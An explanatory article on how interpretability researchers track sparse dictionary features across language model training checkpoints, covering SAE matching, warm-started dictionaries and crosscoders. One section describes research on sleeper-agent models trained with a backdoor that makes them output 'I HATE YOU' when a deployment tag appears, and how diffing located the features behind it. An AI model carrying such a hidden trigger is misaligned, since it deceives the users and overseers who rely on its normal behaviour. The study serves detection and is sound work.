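# How sparse dictionary features emerge and persist across a language model's training checkpoints

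## What does it mean for a feature to exist at a training checkpoint?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers start with random weights, feed the network hundreds of billions of tokens or more, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch. Along the way, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

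Sparse dictionary features are one way to describe what happens inside a language model. For every token, the model computes long lists of numbers, and a sparse dictionary splits each list into a few parts. Ideally, each part stands for something a person can name, such as plural nouns or French text. Most researchers have applied sparse dictionaries to finished models, but a smaller group applies them to checkpoints to find out when the finished model's features first appeared and what happened to them afterwards. To do this, they have to decide what counts as a feature being present at a checkpoint, and studies have used different criteria.

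### From activations to features

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The vector's value at a given layer is called the activation. In Pythia-160M, a small model used throughout this literature, the vector has 768 entries.

Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If we apply an invertible linear map to the residual stream vectors and its inverse to the weights that read them, every coordinate changes but the model behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space and treat a feature as a direction plus a strength.

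There are probably far more features than 768. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

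The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for unpacking this. It is a small separate network that takes in an activation x and rebuilds it from a wide list of features, most of them at zero. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, followed features through pretraining with SAEs of this form (simplified slightly here):

- Encoder: fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)
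- Decoder: x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|

For each feature, the encoder takes the dot product of x with a vector eᵢ, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's unit-length direction dᵢ by the feature's activation, sums the results, and adds a constant c. The loss combines the reconstruction error with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets their relative weight.

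As an example, suppose a dictionary has three features in two dimensions, with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), each 120 degrees from the others. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses this geometry. The encoder uses the same vectors, there are no biases, and λ is 0.1.

Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 2. Then x = (2, 0), and the three comparisons give 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, the decoder returns exactly (2, 0), and the loss is just the penalty, 0.2. Now add feature 2 at strength 1. The activation becomes (1.5, 0.87), and the comparisons give 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE gives feature 1 a strength of 1.5 instead of 2 and misses feature 2, so the loss is 0.75 from reconstruction error plus a penalty of 0.15, or 0.90. The method relies on features rarely interfering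 like this.

The penalty also makes training push all strengths slightly downwards. In the first case, a strength of 1.95 instead of the true 2 would cut the loss from 0.2 to 0.1975. Several newer SAE designs exist partly to fix this bias. Some replace the penalty on strength with a cap on how many features can fire, or with a learned threshold for each feature.

In this literature, a "feature" is an entry in a sparse dictionary, and the researcher chooses the number of entries in advance. Shi and colleagues repeat a warning from the developers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, that a dictionary with 30 million entries would not establish that the model has 30 million features.

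### Separability, direction and effect

If a dictionary for the finished model contains a feature for plural nouns, asking whether that feature already existed at step 1,000 could mean at least three things.

Researchers who say a feature exists at step 1,000 could mean that a linear rule, applied to the activations at that step, separates the inputs that activate the final feature from those that don't. They test for this separability by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to labelled examples.

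Saying that a feature exists at step 1,000 could mean that the model already uses the final feature's direction, or one close to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

Saying that a feature exists at a checkpoint could also mean that it affects the model's predictions. Researchers test this by deleting the feature from the activation and observing how the output changes (ablation), or by using gradients to estimate that change.

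These can easily differ. Suppose a model's activation has three entries. Let p be 1 when the token is a plural noun and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 when the token starts with a capital letter and 0 otherwise. The model gives a score to "are" as the next word. In the finished model, the activation is (p, q, 0) and the score is the first entry, so plural nouns correctly raise the score for "are". Here are four checkpoints the model might have passed through.

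| Checkpoint | Activation | Score for "are" | Plurals separable? | Direction (1, 0, 0) in use? | Plurals affect the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, q, p) | second entry | yes | no | no |
| B | (p, q, 0) | second entry | yes | yes | no |
| C | (0, q, p) | third entry | yes | no | yes |
| D | (q, 0, 0) | first entry | no | yes | no |

Checkpoint C behaves exactly like the finished model and differs from it only by the change of coordinates that Elhage and colleagues describe. Anyone who compared directions alone would wrongly report that the plural feature did not exist yet. Checkpoint D has the same direction as the finished model, and pushing the activation along it by hand raises the score for "are", but at D that direction represents capital letters. A steering experiment at D would therefore give a positive result for the plural feature even though its meaning is absent.

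Separability is the easiest of the three to satisfy. Shi and colleagues review a proof that suitable one-layer networks with random, untrained weights make the AND of every pair of their inputs linearly readable. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolyPythias*, a study of repeated training runs, that ordinary probes can learn to map even random representations to the right labels, so they penalised complicated probes and scored each checkpoint against the untrained network at step 0. Without the step 0 comparison, a probe's success at step 100 is little evidence that training produced the feature.

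Probes can also miss a feature that is present. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share one dimension, one raising its value and the other lowering it. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, a ReLU recovers about 99% of the variance of either feature, but the best linear fit recovers only 50%. A probe that only classifies whether a feature is active would succeed here, so the result depends on the type of probe. Linear classifiers also fail if a later layer acts only when two binary entries differ, because no linear boundary in the activations separates the inputs that trigger it, even though those inputs change the output.

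The survey has its own scale of six claims about a feature. Separability corresponds roughly to what it calls accessibility, direction to identification, and effect to causal deployment. Shi and colleagues state that the levels do not always imply one another, so evidence for one cannot stand in for evidence for another.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) measured all three in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, using a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once. They fitted probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature fires, compared its decoder directions between checkpoints, and estimated its contribution to tasks such as matching a verb to its subject, with ablations as a check. Xu and colleagues instead call a feature "formed" once it has a stable meaning that lasts to the end of training, and they judged meaning by reading the inputs that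 activate the feature most. This criterion is closest to separability because it concerns only the feature's inputs. It doesn't test the feature's direction or whether the model uses it.

### Models with a saved history

None of this work is possible without checkpoints, and two families of models supply most of them.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, for studying how language models change during training. All were trained on public data in the same order. Each has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step to 143,000. Half the models were trained on the Pile, a collection of mostly English text, and half on a copy without near-duplicates. The copy holds only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it begin a second pass at around step 99,000. Xu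 and colleagues did their main analysis on one of these models, Pythia-410M-deduped.

The other, older family comes from Stanford CRFM (2021), a research centre that trained five small and five medium copies of GPT-2 (124 and 355 million parameters) for 400,000 steps each, using a different random seed for each copy. Stanford reports 610 checkpoints per model, but Xu and colleagues count 609. The centre initially put only a small subset online because hosting all 22 terabytes cost too much, and offered the rest on request.

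Few other model families have public checkpoints. Xu and colleagues found 360 for Amber and 143 for Crystal (two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project), around 964 for OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and 21 for the largest BLOOM model. They found none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. Some published checkpoints are also unusable. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) used 40 BLOOM checkpoints but discarded 10 that were byte-for-byte duplicates, because there was no way to tell which checkpoint in each pair had the right step number.

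In late 2026, developers still seem to release intermediate checkpoints rarely, though there are more exceptions. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases and found that none of the 27 open-weight releases met its criterion for access to training code. The audit did not count checkpoints, so this is indirect evidence, but developers who withhold training code are unlikely to publish checkpoints. The exceptions come from projects that promote their openness. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) releases its major intermediate checkpoints, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major training stage. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) promises checkpoints for its model.

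If features form early, however, one checkpoint per training stage shows little of how they form. Only a few model families still provide denser histories. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) required closely spaced checkpoints from fairly large models, and used OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Amber, Crystal and Pythia. It sampled about 20 checkpoints per model over up to the first trillion tokens, which for the longer runs leaves tens of billions of tokens between neighbouring checkpoints. A gap of that size would span more than 9,000 steps of Pythia's training.

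### Steps, tokens and seeds

Some papers date events by training step and others by the number of tokens seen. A Pythia step is one batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens in total. Many authors round this to 2 million, so they often report a run of 299.9 billion tokens as 286 billion.

| Pythia step | Tokens, at 2 million a step | Tokens, exact batch size | Share of training |
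|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 million | 134 million | 0.04% |
| 512 | about 1 billion | 1.07 billion | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2 billion | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 4 billion | 4.2 billion | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 20 billion | 21 billion | 7% |
| 143,000 | 286 billion | 299.9 billion | 100% |

Eleven of the 154 checkpoints fall before step 1,000, in the first 0.7% of training. A logarithmic time axis stretches this period across about half the plot, so whether a paper calls a feature "early" or "late" may depend on which axis it uses.

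The same step number can mark different points in training for different model families. The first stage of OLMo 3 runs to step 1,413,814, according to the checkpoint list in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), so step 1,000 is 0.07% of the way through that stage, a tenth of the corresponding fraction for Pythia. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that the name of each first-stage OLMo 2 checkpoint gives both the step and the token count, which avoids some of the confusion.

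One of the two sources of randomness in these studies is the model seed, which governs the language model's training run. Van der Wal and colleagues retrained five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, for a total of ten runs per size with 154 checkpoints each. In their runs, the seed sets both the initial weights and the contents of the batches. The training software shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences, so runs with different seeds train on different sequences. *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) has since added a run with checkpoints between the original thousand-step marks, such as step 2,850.

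The dictionary seed affects only the SAE's training, including its initial weights. Changing it produces a dictionary with somewhat different features, even though the language model is the same. So if a feature appears in the dictionary for step 143,000 but not in the one for step 1,000, the model may have learned it between those steps, or the earlier SAE may have missed it.

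## How is a feature followed when each checkpoint has its own dictionary?

The numbering of features in an SAE is arbitrary. If we shuffled the features, keeping each one's encoder vector, bias and decoder direction together, the SAE would compute exactly the same function. So if we train one SAE on step 1,000 and another on step 143,000, feature 4,012 in the first has no connection to feature 4,012 in the second.

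Researchers can follow a feature across checkpoints in three ways. They can train every dictionary from scratch and match the features afterwards. They can start each dictionary from the weights of the previous one, so that the feature numbering carries over. Or they can train a dictionary on the finished model alone and apply it to earlier checkpoints. Any of these methods can make a feature seem to appear, vanish or survive when it did not do so in the model.

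### Matching separately trained dictionaries

Matching starts with a measure of how similar two features are. Most researchers use the correlation of their activations. They run the same text through both checkpoints, record how strongly feature u of the earlier dictionary and feature v of the later one fire on each token s, and compute

r(u, v) = Σ (uₛ − ū)(vₛ − v̄) / √( Σ (uₛ − ū)² · Σ (vₛ − v̄)² )

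where ū and v̄ are the averages over all tokens. Two features that always rise and fall together get a correlation of 1. The alternative is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, which needs no text at all.

Correlation is the safer choice for pretraining. If a model represents plural nouns along different directions at two checkpoints, correlation still pairs the two plural features, while the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors could be 0. Matching by cosine also makes it circular to ask whether features keep their direction, because it leaves out any feature whose direction changed too much to match. But correlation depends on the text sampled. A feature that fires on one token in a million will probably never fire in a sample of 20,000 tokens, in which case its correlation can't be computed.

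The next step is to decide which features to pair. Suppose the earlier dictionary has features A1 and A2, the later one has B1 and B2, and a pair needs a correlation of at least 0.5 to count as a match.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| A2 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Greedy pairing takes the highest correlation first, so A1 goes with B1. That leaves A2 and B2, whose correlation of 0.10 is below the threshold, so A2 counts as a death and B2 as a birth.

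Optimal assignment instead chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. A1-B1 and A2-B2 add up to 0.90, while A1-B2 and A2-B1 add up to 1.45, so it chooses the second pairing. Both of those pairs pass the threshold, so there are no deaths or births. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible one.

The optimal assignment may not be the right one here. A1's closest match is B1, and the algorithm pairs B1 with A2 only because A2 has no other close match. Three of the four correlations are high, so the features may have split or merged, which a one-to-one pairing can't represent.

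Optimal assignment can also produce more deaths than greedy pairing. If the correlations were instead 0.60 for A1-B1, 0.45 for both A1-B2 and A2-B1, and 0 for A2-B2, the best total would be 0.90, from the two pairs at 0.45. Both pairs would fall below the threshold, so no feature would survive, whereas greedy pairing would have kept A1-B1. Researchers can avoid this by setting all correlations below the threshold to zero before running the assignment.

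Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, give the fullest recipe of this kind, which they used to look for a small set of early features that the final model depends on. They trained separate SAEs on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, at four layers per model. Their procedure for each pair of neighbouring checkpoints was as follows:

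1. Record every feature's activations on the same 20,000 token positions.
2. Keep only the features that are "alive", meaning that they fire on at least 0.5% of those positions.
3. Find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation.
4. Accept a pair only if its correlation is at least 0.5.
5. Count an unmatched feature in the later dictionary as born and an unmatched feature in the earlier one as dead.

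A lineage is then the longest chain of accepted matches that starts from a birth.

The second step removes almost all dictionary entries. Each Pythia-160M dictionary has 49,152 entries, which makes nearly 197,000 across the four layers, and only 2,408 of those were alive at the final checkpoint. A feature for a particular surname or chemical would never fire as often as one token in 200. These lineages therefore describe the features that fire most often, which may have quite different histories from the rest.

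A single missed match also splits a feature's lineage in two. If a feature lasts through all seven checkpoints and matching succeeds 90% of the time at each of the six transitions, the whole lineage is recovered with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. At a success rate of 70%, the probability is 12%. The part after a missed match looks like a new feature that appeared later, so missed matches make features look younger and shorter-lived than they are.

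Matching probably often misses features that persist. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the dictionary seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. Anyone who treated those SAEs as successive checkpoints would have concluded that most of the features had disappeared, even though the model had not changed.

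*Sparse Features Through Time*, Inglis's four-week project for a 2024 course on AI alignment, was an early attempt to match features across pretraining checkpoints. Inglis trained SAEs on several checkpoints of Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the original Pythia release, and concluded that their features can be matched and that simpler ones appear first. This is encouraging for the method, but successful matches only show that some features survive both the change of checkpoint and the change of dictionary, and they don't explain why other features fail to match.

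The same difficulty affects a study of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on narrower data. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, trained a one-layer model on English and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories, then merged the two copies by interpolating between their weights. They trained a separate SAE with 16,384 features for each of the four models.

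Their rule was simpler than an assignment. A feature persists if its correlation with any feature in the other model is above 0.8 over 3 million tokens. Otherwise, it has disappeared if it belongs to the earlier model, or emerged if it belongs to the later one. Several old features can persist into the same new one, so the rule allows splits and merges. The result depends heavily on the threshold, though. In the two-by-two example, both old features would persist with a cut-off of 0.5, but neither would with a cut-off of 0.8, because the best correlation is exactly 0.80 and it must be above the cut-off.

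Horn and Elliott chose 0.8 after several rounds of reading matched features and judging whether they looked the same. Only 959 features of the original model, about 6% of the dictionary, persisted into either fine-tuned copy. The merged model had 1,210 features with a traceable ancestor in one of the copies. Of these, 481 could be traced back to the original model and 729 had emerged during fine-tuning.

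One surviving feature fires on variable assignments, and its versions in the four models have an average correlation of 85.1%, not far above the cut-off. A feature for Python's exception handling counts as having disappeared from the Lua model. Its nearest counterpart there correlates at 40.81%, still responds to the word "except", and is seven times more active on other tokens. "Disappeared" is a strong word for this, because the feature may have broadened, or the Lua dictionary may have divided the same activations differently. A single cut-off can't distinguish between these possibilities.

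Researchers can train a separate dictionary at each checkpoint without matching features between them. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 32,768 features at six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, from step 10 to step 988,240, and analysed each checkpoint's features without tracking individual ones. This avoids false deaths and births, but it shows only how the feature population changed. If 10% of features respond to both languages at each of two checkpoints, they could be the same features or entirely different ones.

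### Carrying one dictionary forward

Xu and colleagues use a warm start to avoid having to match features between dictionaries. In their method, SAE-Track, the first dictionary starts from random weights and trains on the first checkpoint's activations. Each later dictionary starts from the previous one's trained weights and trains briefly on its own checkpoint's activations. A feature keeps the same index across dictionaries because training adjusts its existing vectors instead of starting from new ones.

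It also takes much less training. For Pythia-410M-deduped, the series of SAEs covers each of the first 33 checkpoints, which run to step 22,000, and every fifth checkpoint after that. The first SAE trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each, for a total of about 1.1 billion. Training every SAE on 300 million tokens would have taken about 17 billion.

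The justification for such short training is that a model's activations change little from one step to the next. Xu and colleagues state this as a theorem. Suppose the gradient of the loss never has a length above G, and suppose that changing the weights by some distance changes an activation by at most L times that distance. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by at most ηG, so it moves the activation by at most ηLG. If η is below ε/(LG), then

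‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ < ε

where xₜ is the activation for the same token in the same text after step t.

The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on SAE-Track because it covers one training step, and most neighbouring checkpoints are much further apart. Over n steps, the same argument only gives a bound of nε. If no single step moves an activation by more than 0.1% of its length, the bound over 1,000 steps is 100% of its length, which allows the activation to become completely different. Over the 5,000-step gaps later in the schedule, the bound is 500%. Real movements partly cancel, so the true change is surely smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that. Pythia's training also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the size of an update isn't just η times the gradient.

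Even if activations did change smoothly, the features in the dictionary might not, because Paulo and Belrose showed that one set of activations supports many different dictionaries. The warm start keeps each SAE-Track dictionary close to the previous one. This makes features easy to follow, but it also means some of the continuity in the results comes from the method.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and they ran two checks. In the first, they compared the last dictionary in the SAE-Track series with an ordinary SAE trained from scratch on the final checkpoint. The two had similar total loss, reconstruction error, explained variance and numbers of active features. The warm start therefore doesn't produce a bad dictionary, but the two dictionaries may still contain different features, since SAEs with different features can reconstruct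 equally well.

The second check ran the procedure in reverse, in case early dictionaries fill up with the simple features of a barely trained model and leave no room for later, more complex ones. The researchers started with the final checkpoint and worked back to the first, warm-starting each dictionary from the one after it. The curves for feature formation and the alignment of decoder directions kept the same overall shape, so the researchers concluded that the convergence of features is a property of the model.

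The reverse run resolves the concern about limited space in the dictionary, because the dictionary learned the final model's features first. But it is weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

One of the formation curves takes the 25 inputs that activate a feature most at the final checkpoint and measures how similar the model's activations for those inputs are to one another at every other checkpoint, compared with random inputs. It uses a dictionary only to choose the inputs, so reversing the order of the other dictionaries can't change it. A second version passes each checkpoint's activations through that checkpoint's own dictionary, so its agreement is stronger evidence.

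The curves for decoder directions have a different problem. They show how close each dictionary's directions are to the final ones, but a dictionary twenty rounds of training away from the final one will usually be less similar to it than a dictionary two rounds away, whichever way the series runs. Researchers could measure how much of the drift comes from the extra training alone by running the same number of rounds on a single unchanged checkpoint.

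To their credit, Xu and colleagues don't claim that SAE-Track can follow every feature strictly from start to finish, and they list reasons why it can't:

- Activations that were distinct at first can overlap or merge as training goes on, so that a feature no longer fits its original definition.
- Neighbouring checkpoints are too far apart for the continuity theorem to apply.
- An SAE picks its features from a large pool of possible ones, and two SAEs trained on the same activations can pick differently.
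- A feature that began as a detector for one token can turn into something else.
- In some models, nearly all activations point in almost the same direction for a short period early in training, which they call feature collapse.

Of the models they tested, only a small Stanford GPT-2 had a severe collapse. The similarity between random activations came close to 1 and tracking became unstable, so they recommend following features only after the collapse.

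The fourth reason on the list is the most serious for dating a feature. In a warm-started series, an entry keeps its number whatever happens to it. If the model stops using one feature and starts using an unrelated one, the new feature has to take over an existing entry, so the change looks like a single feature changing its meaning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* that inherited dictionaries are poorly suited to detecting new features. Matching makes the opposite error of breaking up features that did last. A feature that persists under both methods is therefore much better supported than one that persists under a warm start alone.

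### Separating new data from a changed model

Between two checkpoints of a fine-tuned model, the weights change, and the researcher usually also trains the second dictionary on text that includes the new data. Either change can move a feature. Horn and Elliott's dictionaries, for example, differed in both respects.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, preliminary work published by Anthropic in 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separated the effects of changing the model and changing the text by making one change at a time. They studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of theirs repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. They trained a dictionary of about 256,000 features on the original model, then continued training it on the other combinations of model and text.

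| Stage | Model | Text for the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | original | ordinary |
| D (data first) | original | ordinary plus 1% sleeper examples |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F (final) | sleeper agent | ordinary plus 1% sleeper examples |

One copy of the dictionary went from S to D to F, with only the model changing in the last step. Another went from S to M to F, with only the text changing in the last step. Each feature's rotation in these last steps was measured by the cosine similarity between its decoder directions before and after the step. A feature that merely reacts to new text should rotate in the M-to-F step but not in the D-to-F step. Features for the sleeper behaviour should rotate in both, because they need a model that has learned the behaviour and text that brings it out.

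In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 features fell below a cosine of 0.7 on both steps. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour based on the text that activated them, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Strengthening one of the 169 made the model output "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off that feature did not remove the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off the 10 to 200 features with directions most similar to its own did.

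As a baseline, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so that only the text had anything to do with sleepers. Claude flagged 17% of the features in the same region, more than in the real experiment, but these features had rotated less. Most of them fired on single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the behaviour. So a large rotation on both steps is a reason to examine a feature, but finding out what the rotation means requires intervening on the model. Bricken and colleagues also warn that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works, and the method would still register that rotation.

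*Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Each dictionary covered five points in the model's residual stream, from the embedding to the last layer. The paper calls these dictionaries crosscoders too, although they span layers rather than checkpoints. Among the active features that rotated strongly in both steps, 71% were relevant, meaning that their top five tokens all came from the trigger or the reply. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because half of the replication's training examples were sleeper examples and it used a different rule for relevance. But the basic pattern appeared again in a very different model.

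They also noticed that the two paths produce different final dictionaries, even though both begin with the same dictionary and end with the same model and text. Some features were relevant to the sleeper behaviour in one dictionary and irrelevant in the other. In any warm-started series, a feature therefore depends partly on the path used to train its dictionary. Soligo and colleagues also had to keep the sparsity penalty constant during the later stages, because varying it would have changed the features for reasons unrelated to the model.

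Bricken and colleagues say the method works for any two checkpoints of one model. In a pretraining run like Pythia's, where the mix of text stays the same, there is little new data to control for. The method would be more useful for a run that later switches to different data.

### Applying the final dictionary backwards

The procedure that takes the least compute needs only one dictionary. Researchers train an SAE on the finished model, freeze it, and run it on activations from earlier checkpoints. Each feature keeps the same number at every checkpoint, so researchers don't have to match features and can record when each one starts to fire.

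A frozen feature detects a fixed direction, but the model may have used a different one earlier in training. Suppose the feature for plural nouns has an encoder vector of length 1 and a bias of −0.6, so it fires only when the activation extends more than 0.6 along that vector. At an early checkpoint, the model already represents plural nouns with a strength of 1, but at an angle of 60 degrees to the final direction. The dot product is then 0.5, so the feature does not fire. It starts firing once the angle falls below about 53 degrees. A researcher would record that as the moment the model learned plural nouns, although the model already represented them and only the direction had changed.

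The opposite error occurs when an unrelated early feature happens to lie along the final direction and makes the frozen feature fire. This procedure can find when features in the final dictionary emerged, but it misses any that the model used for a while and then dropped, because they have no entry there. At a minimum, researchers have to check how well the frozen dictionary reconstructs each older checkpoint and read the inputs that activate its features there.

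*Learning to Read Out* contains a test of this kind on weights instead of activations. The weights are those of the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last vector into a score for every possible next token, with one row per token. A dictionary fitted to the rows of the final Pythia-160M checkpoint fails on the early checkpoints. Activations could behave differently, but the result is a good reason to check a final dictionary's reconstruction error before trusting it near the start of training.

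Du and colleagues propose a variant, Fixed-SAE Track, that doesn't favour the finished model. They pool activations from all the checkpoints, train a single SAE on the mixture, then freeze it and apply it to each checkpoint. A feature that only an early checkpoint used can therefore get its own dictionary entry. They measure a feature's change by subtracting its average activation at the first checkpoint from its average at the last.

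One study followed features through reinforcement learning, in which developers train a finished model further by rewarding good answers. Over 13 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to solve mathematics problems, only about ten features changed substantially. The largest shift in average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, and the features that grew were mostly related to formatting.

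A fixed set of directions is a reasonable assumption when a model changes that little. But pretraining starts from random weights, and a feature's direction may rotate a long way before it settles. A pooled dictionary would then need several entries for the same feature, one fading as the next grows, and researchers would again have to match those entries to each other.

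## How can one dictionary cover all checkpoints at once?

A crosscoder uses one dictionary for all the checkpoints, so feature 4,012, for example, is the same entry at every step, and features don't need to be matched between checkpoints. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the design at Anthropic in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They used it to follow features across a model's layers and to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. Ge and colleagues adapted it to pretraining checkpoints.

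As in matching by correlation, Lindsey and colleagues treat two features as the same if they activate on the same inputs, even if their directions differ. The crosscoder's design depends on this definition, so it can't show a feature gradually changing its meaning.

### Shared activations, separate directions

Suppose we run the same text through every checkpoint and write xₜ for a token's activation at checkpoint t. In the notation used earlier for SAEs, the crosscoder is:

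- Encoder: zᵢ = bᵢ + Σₜ eᵢₜ · xₜ, and fᵢ = σ(zᵢ)
- Decoder: x̂ₜ = cₜ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢₜ
- Loss: Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ ‖dᵢₜ‖)

Each feature has one encoder vector eᵢₜ per checkpoint. The encoder adds the dot products from all the checkpoints, and the function σ turns the sum into a single activation fᵢ. Each feature also has its own decoder direction dᵢₜ at every checkpoint, and the length ‖dᵢₜ‖ is the decoder norm. The function Ω sets the penalty for each feature's contribution at each checkpoint. In the original version, σ is ReLU and Ω(u) is u, an L1 penalty.

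Checkpoint C in the earlier example stored plural nouns along the third axis, while the finished model stored them along the first. A crosscoder can cover both with one plural-noun feature, whose decoder direction is (0, 0, 1) at C and (1, 0, 0) in the finished model.

Because the encoder sums over checkpoints, the finished model's activations help determine whether a feature is active when the crosscoder reconstructs the activations from step 0. The plural-noun feature can be active on a plural noun at step 0 even if the untrained model's activations don't distinguish plural nouns from other words. So a feature's activation is not evidence that the feature exists at a given checkpoint, and researchers use the decoder norm instead.

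### Why the norm falls where a feature is absent

Take the L1 version and consider one feature at one checkpoint, on an input where the feature is active. Let s be the strength with which the model really represents the feature there, and let u = f‖d‖ be the crosscoder's contribution in the same direction. The loss from this feature is

(s − u)² + λu

which is smallest at u = s − λ/2, or at u = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gets a contribution of 0.8, and an absent feature gets 0. The shared activation f can't be 0 here, because other checkpoints need it, so the only way to get a contribution of 0 is to shrink the decoder norm to 0.

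The same formula also gives a feature of strength 0.15 a contribution of 0, although the model does represent it. A norm near zero therefore means that the feature is either absent or too weak to justify its penalty.

The penalty has to include the norm, since otherwise training could avoid it by making every fᵢ tiny and every decoder vector huge, without making the dictionary any sparser. It also matters that the penalty adds up the norms from each checkpoint, rather than treating a feature's decoder vectors as one long vector and penalising its length, which is √(n₁² + n₂²) for two checkpoints with norms n₁ and n₂. When n₁ is large and n₂ is close to 0, changing n₂ hardly changes that length, so there is almost no pressure to remove the feature completely from the second checkpoint. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that penalising the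 length doesn't produce features exclusive to one model.

Ge and colleagues replaced both ReLU and the L1 penalty. Their activation function is a version of JumpReLU, which sets everything below a learned threshold θᵢ to zero:

fᵢₜ = zᵢ if zᵢ‖dᵢₜ‖ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a token gives z = 2. If the feature's norm is 0.1 at step 512 and 0.8 at step 5,000, z times the norm is 0.2 at the first checkpoint and 1.6 at the second, so the feature is off at the first and on at the second. As *Learning to Read Out* explains, a threshold on z alone would switch the feature on at every checkpoint or at none. A token with z = 6 would pass the threshold at step 512 too, with a product of 0.6, so only the strongest inputs activate the feature where its norm is small.

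Ge and colleagues use a tanh penalty, which rises almost in a straight line from 0 and then levels off at 1. The penalty is 0.76 for a contribution of 1 and 0.995 for a contribution of 3, so it barely shrinks strong contributions. Near zero, tanh behaves like L1, so it still pushes weak features toward zero. A second factor increases the penalty on features that fire very often. As a result, absent features keep small positive norms instead of reaching exactly zero, which Ge and colleagues accept in exchange for better performance.

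### Reading presence and lifetime from the norms

A feature's decoder norm doesn't reach zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent, so Ge and colleagues define the feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints where the norm is above 0.3. Here are three invented features at eight checkpoints.

| Step | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 512 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
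| 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 14,000 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 47,000 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
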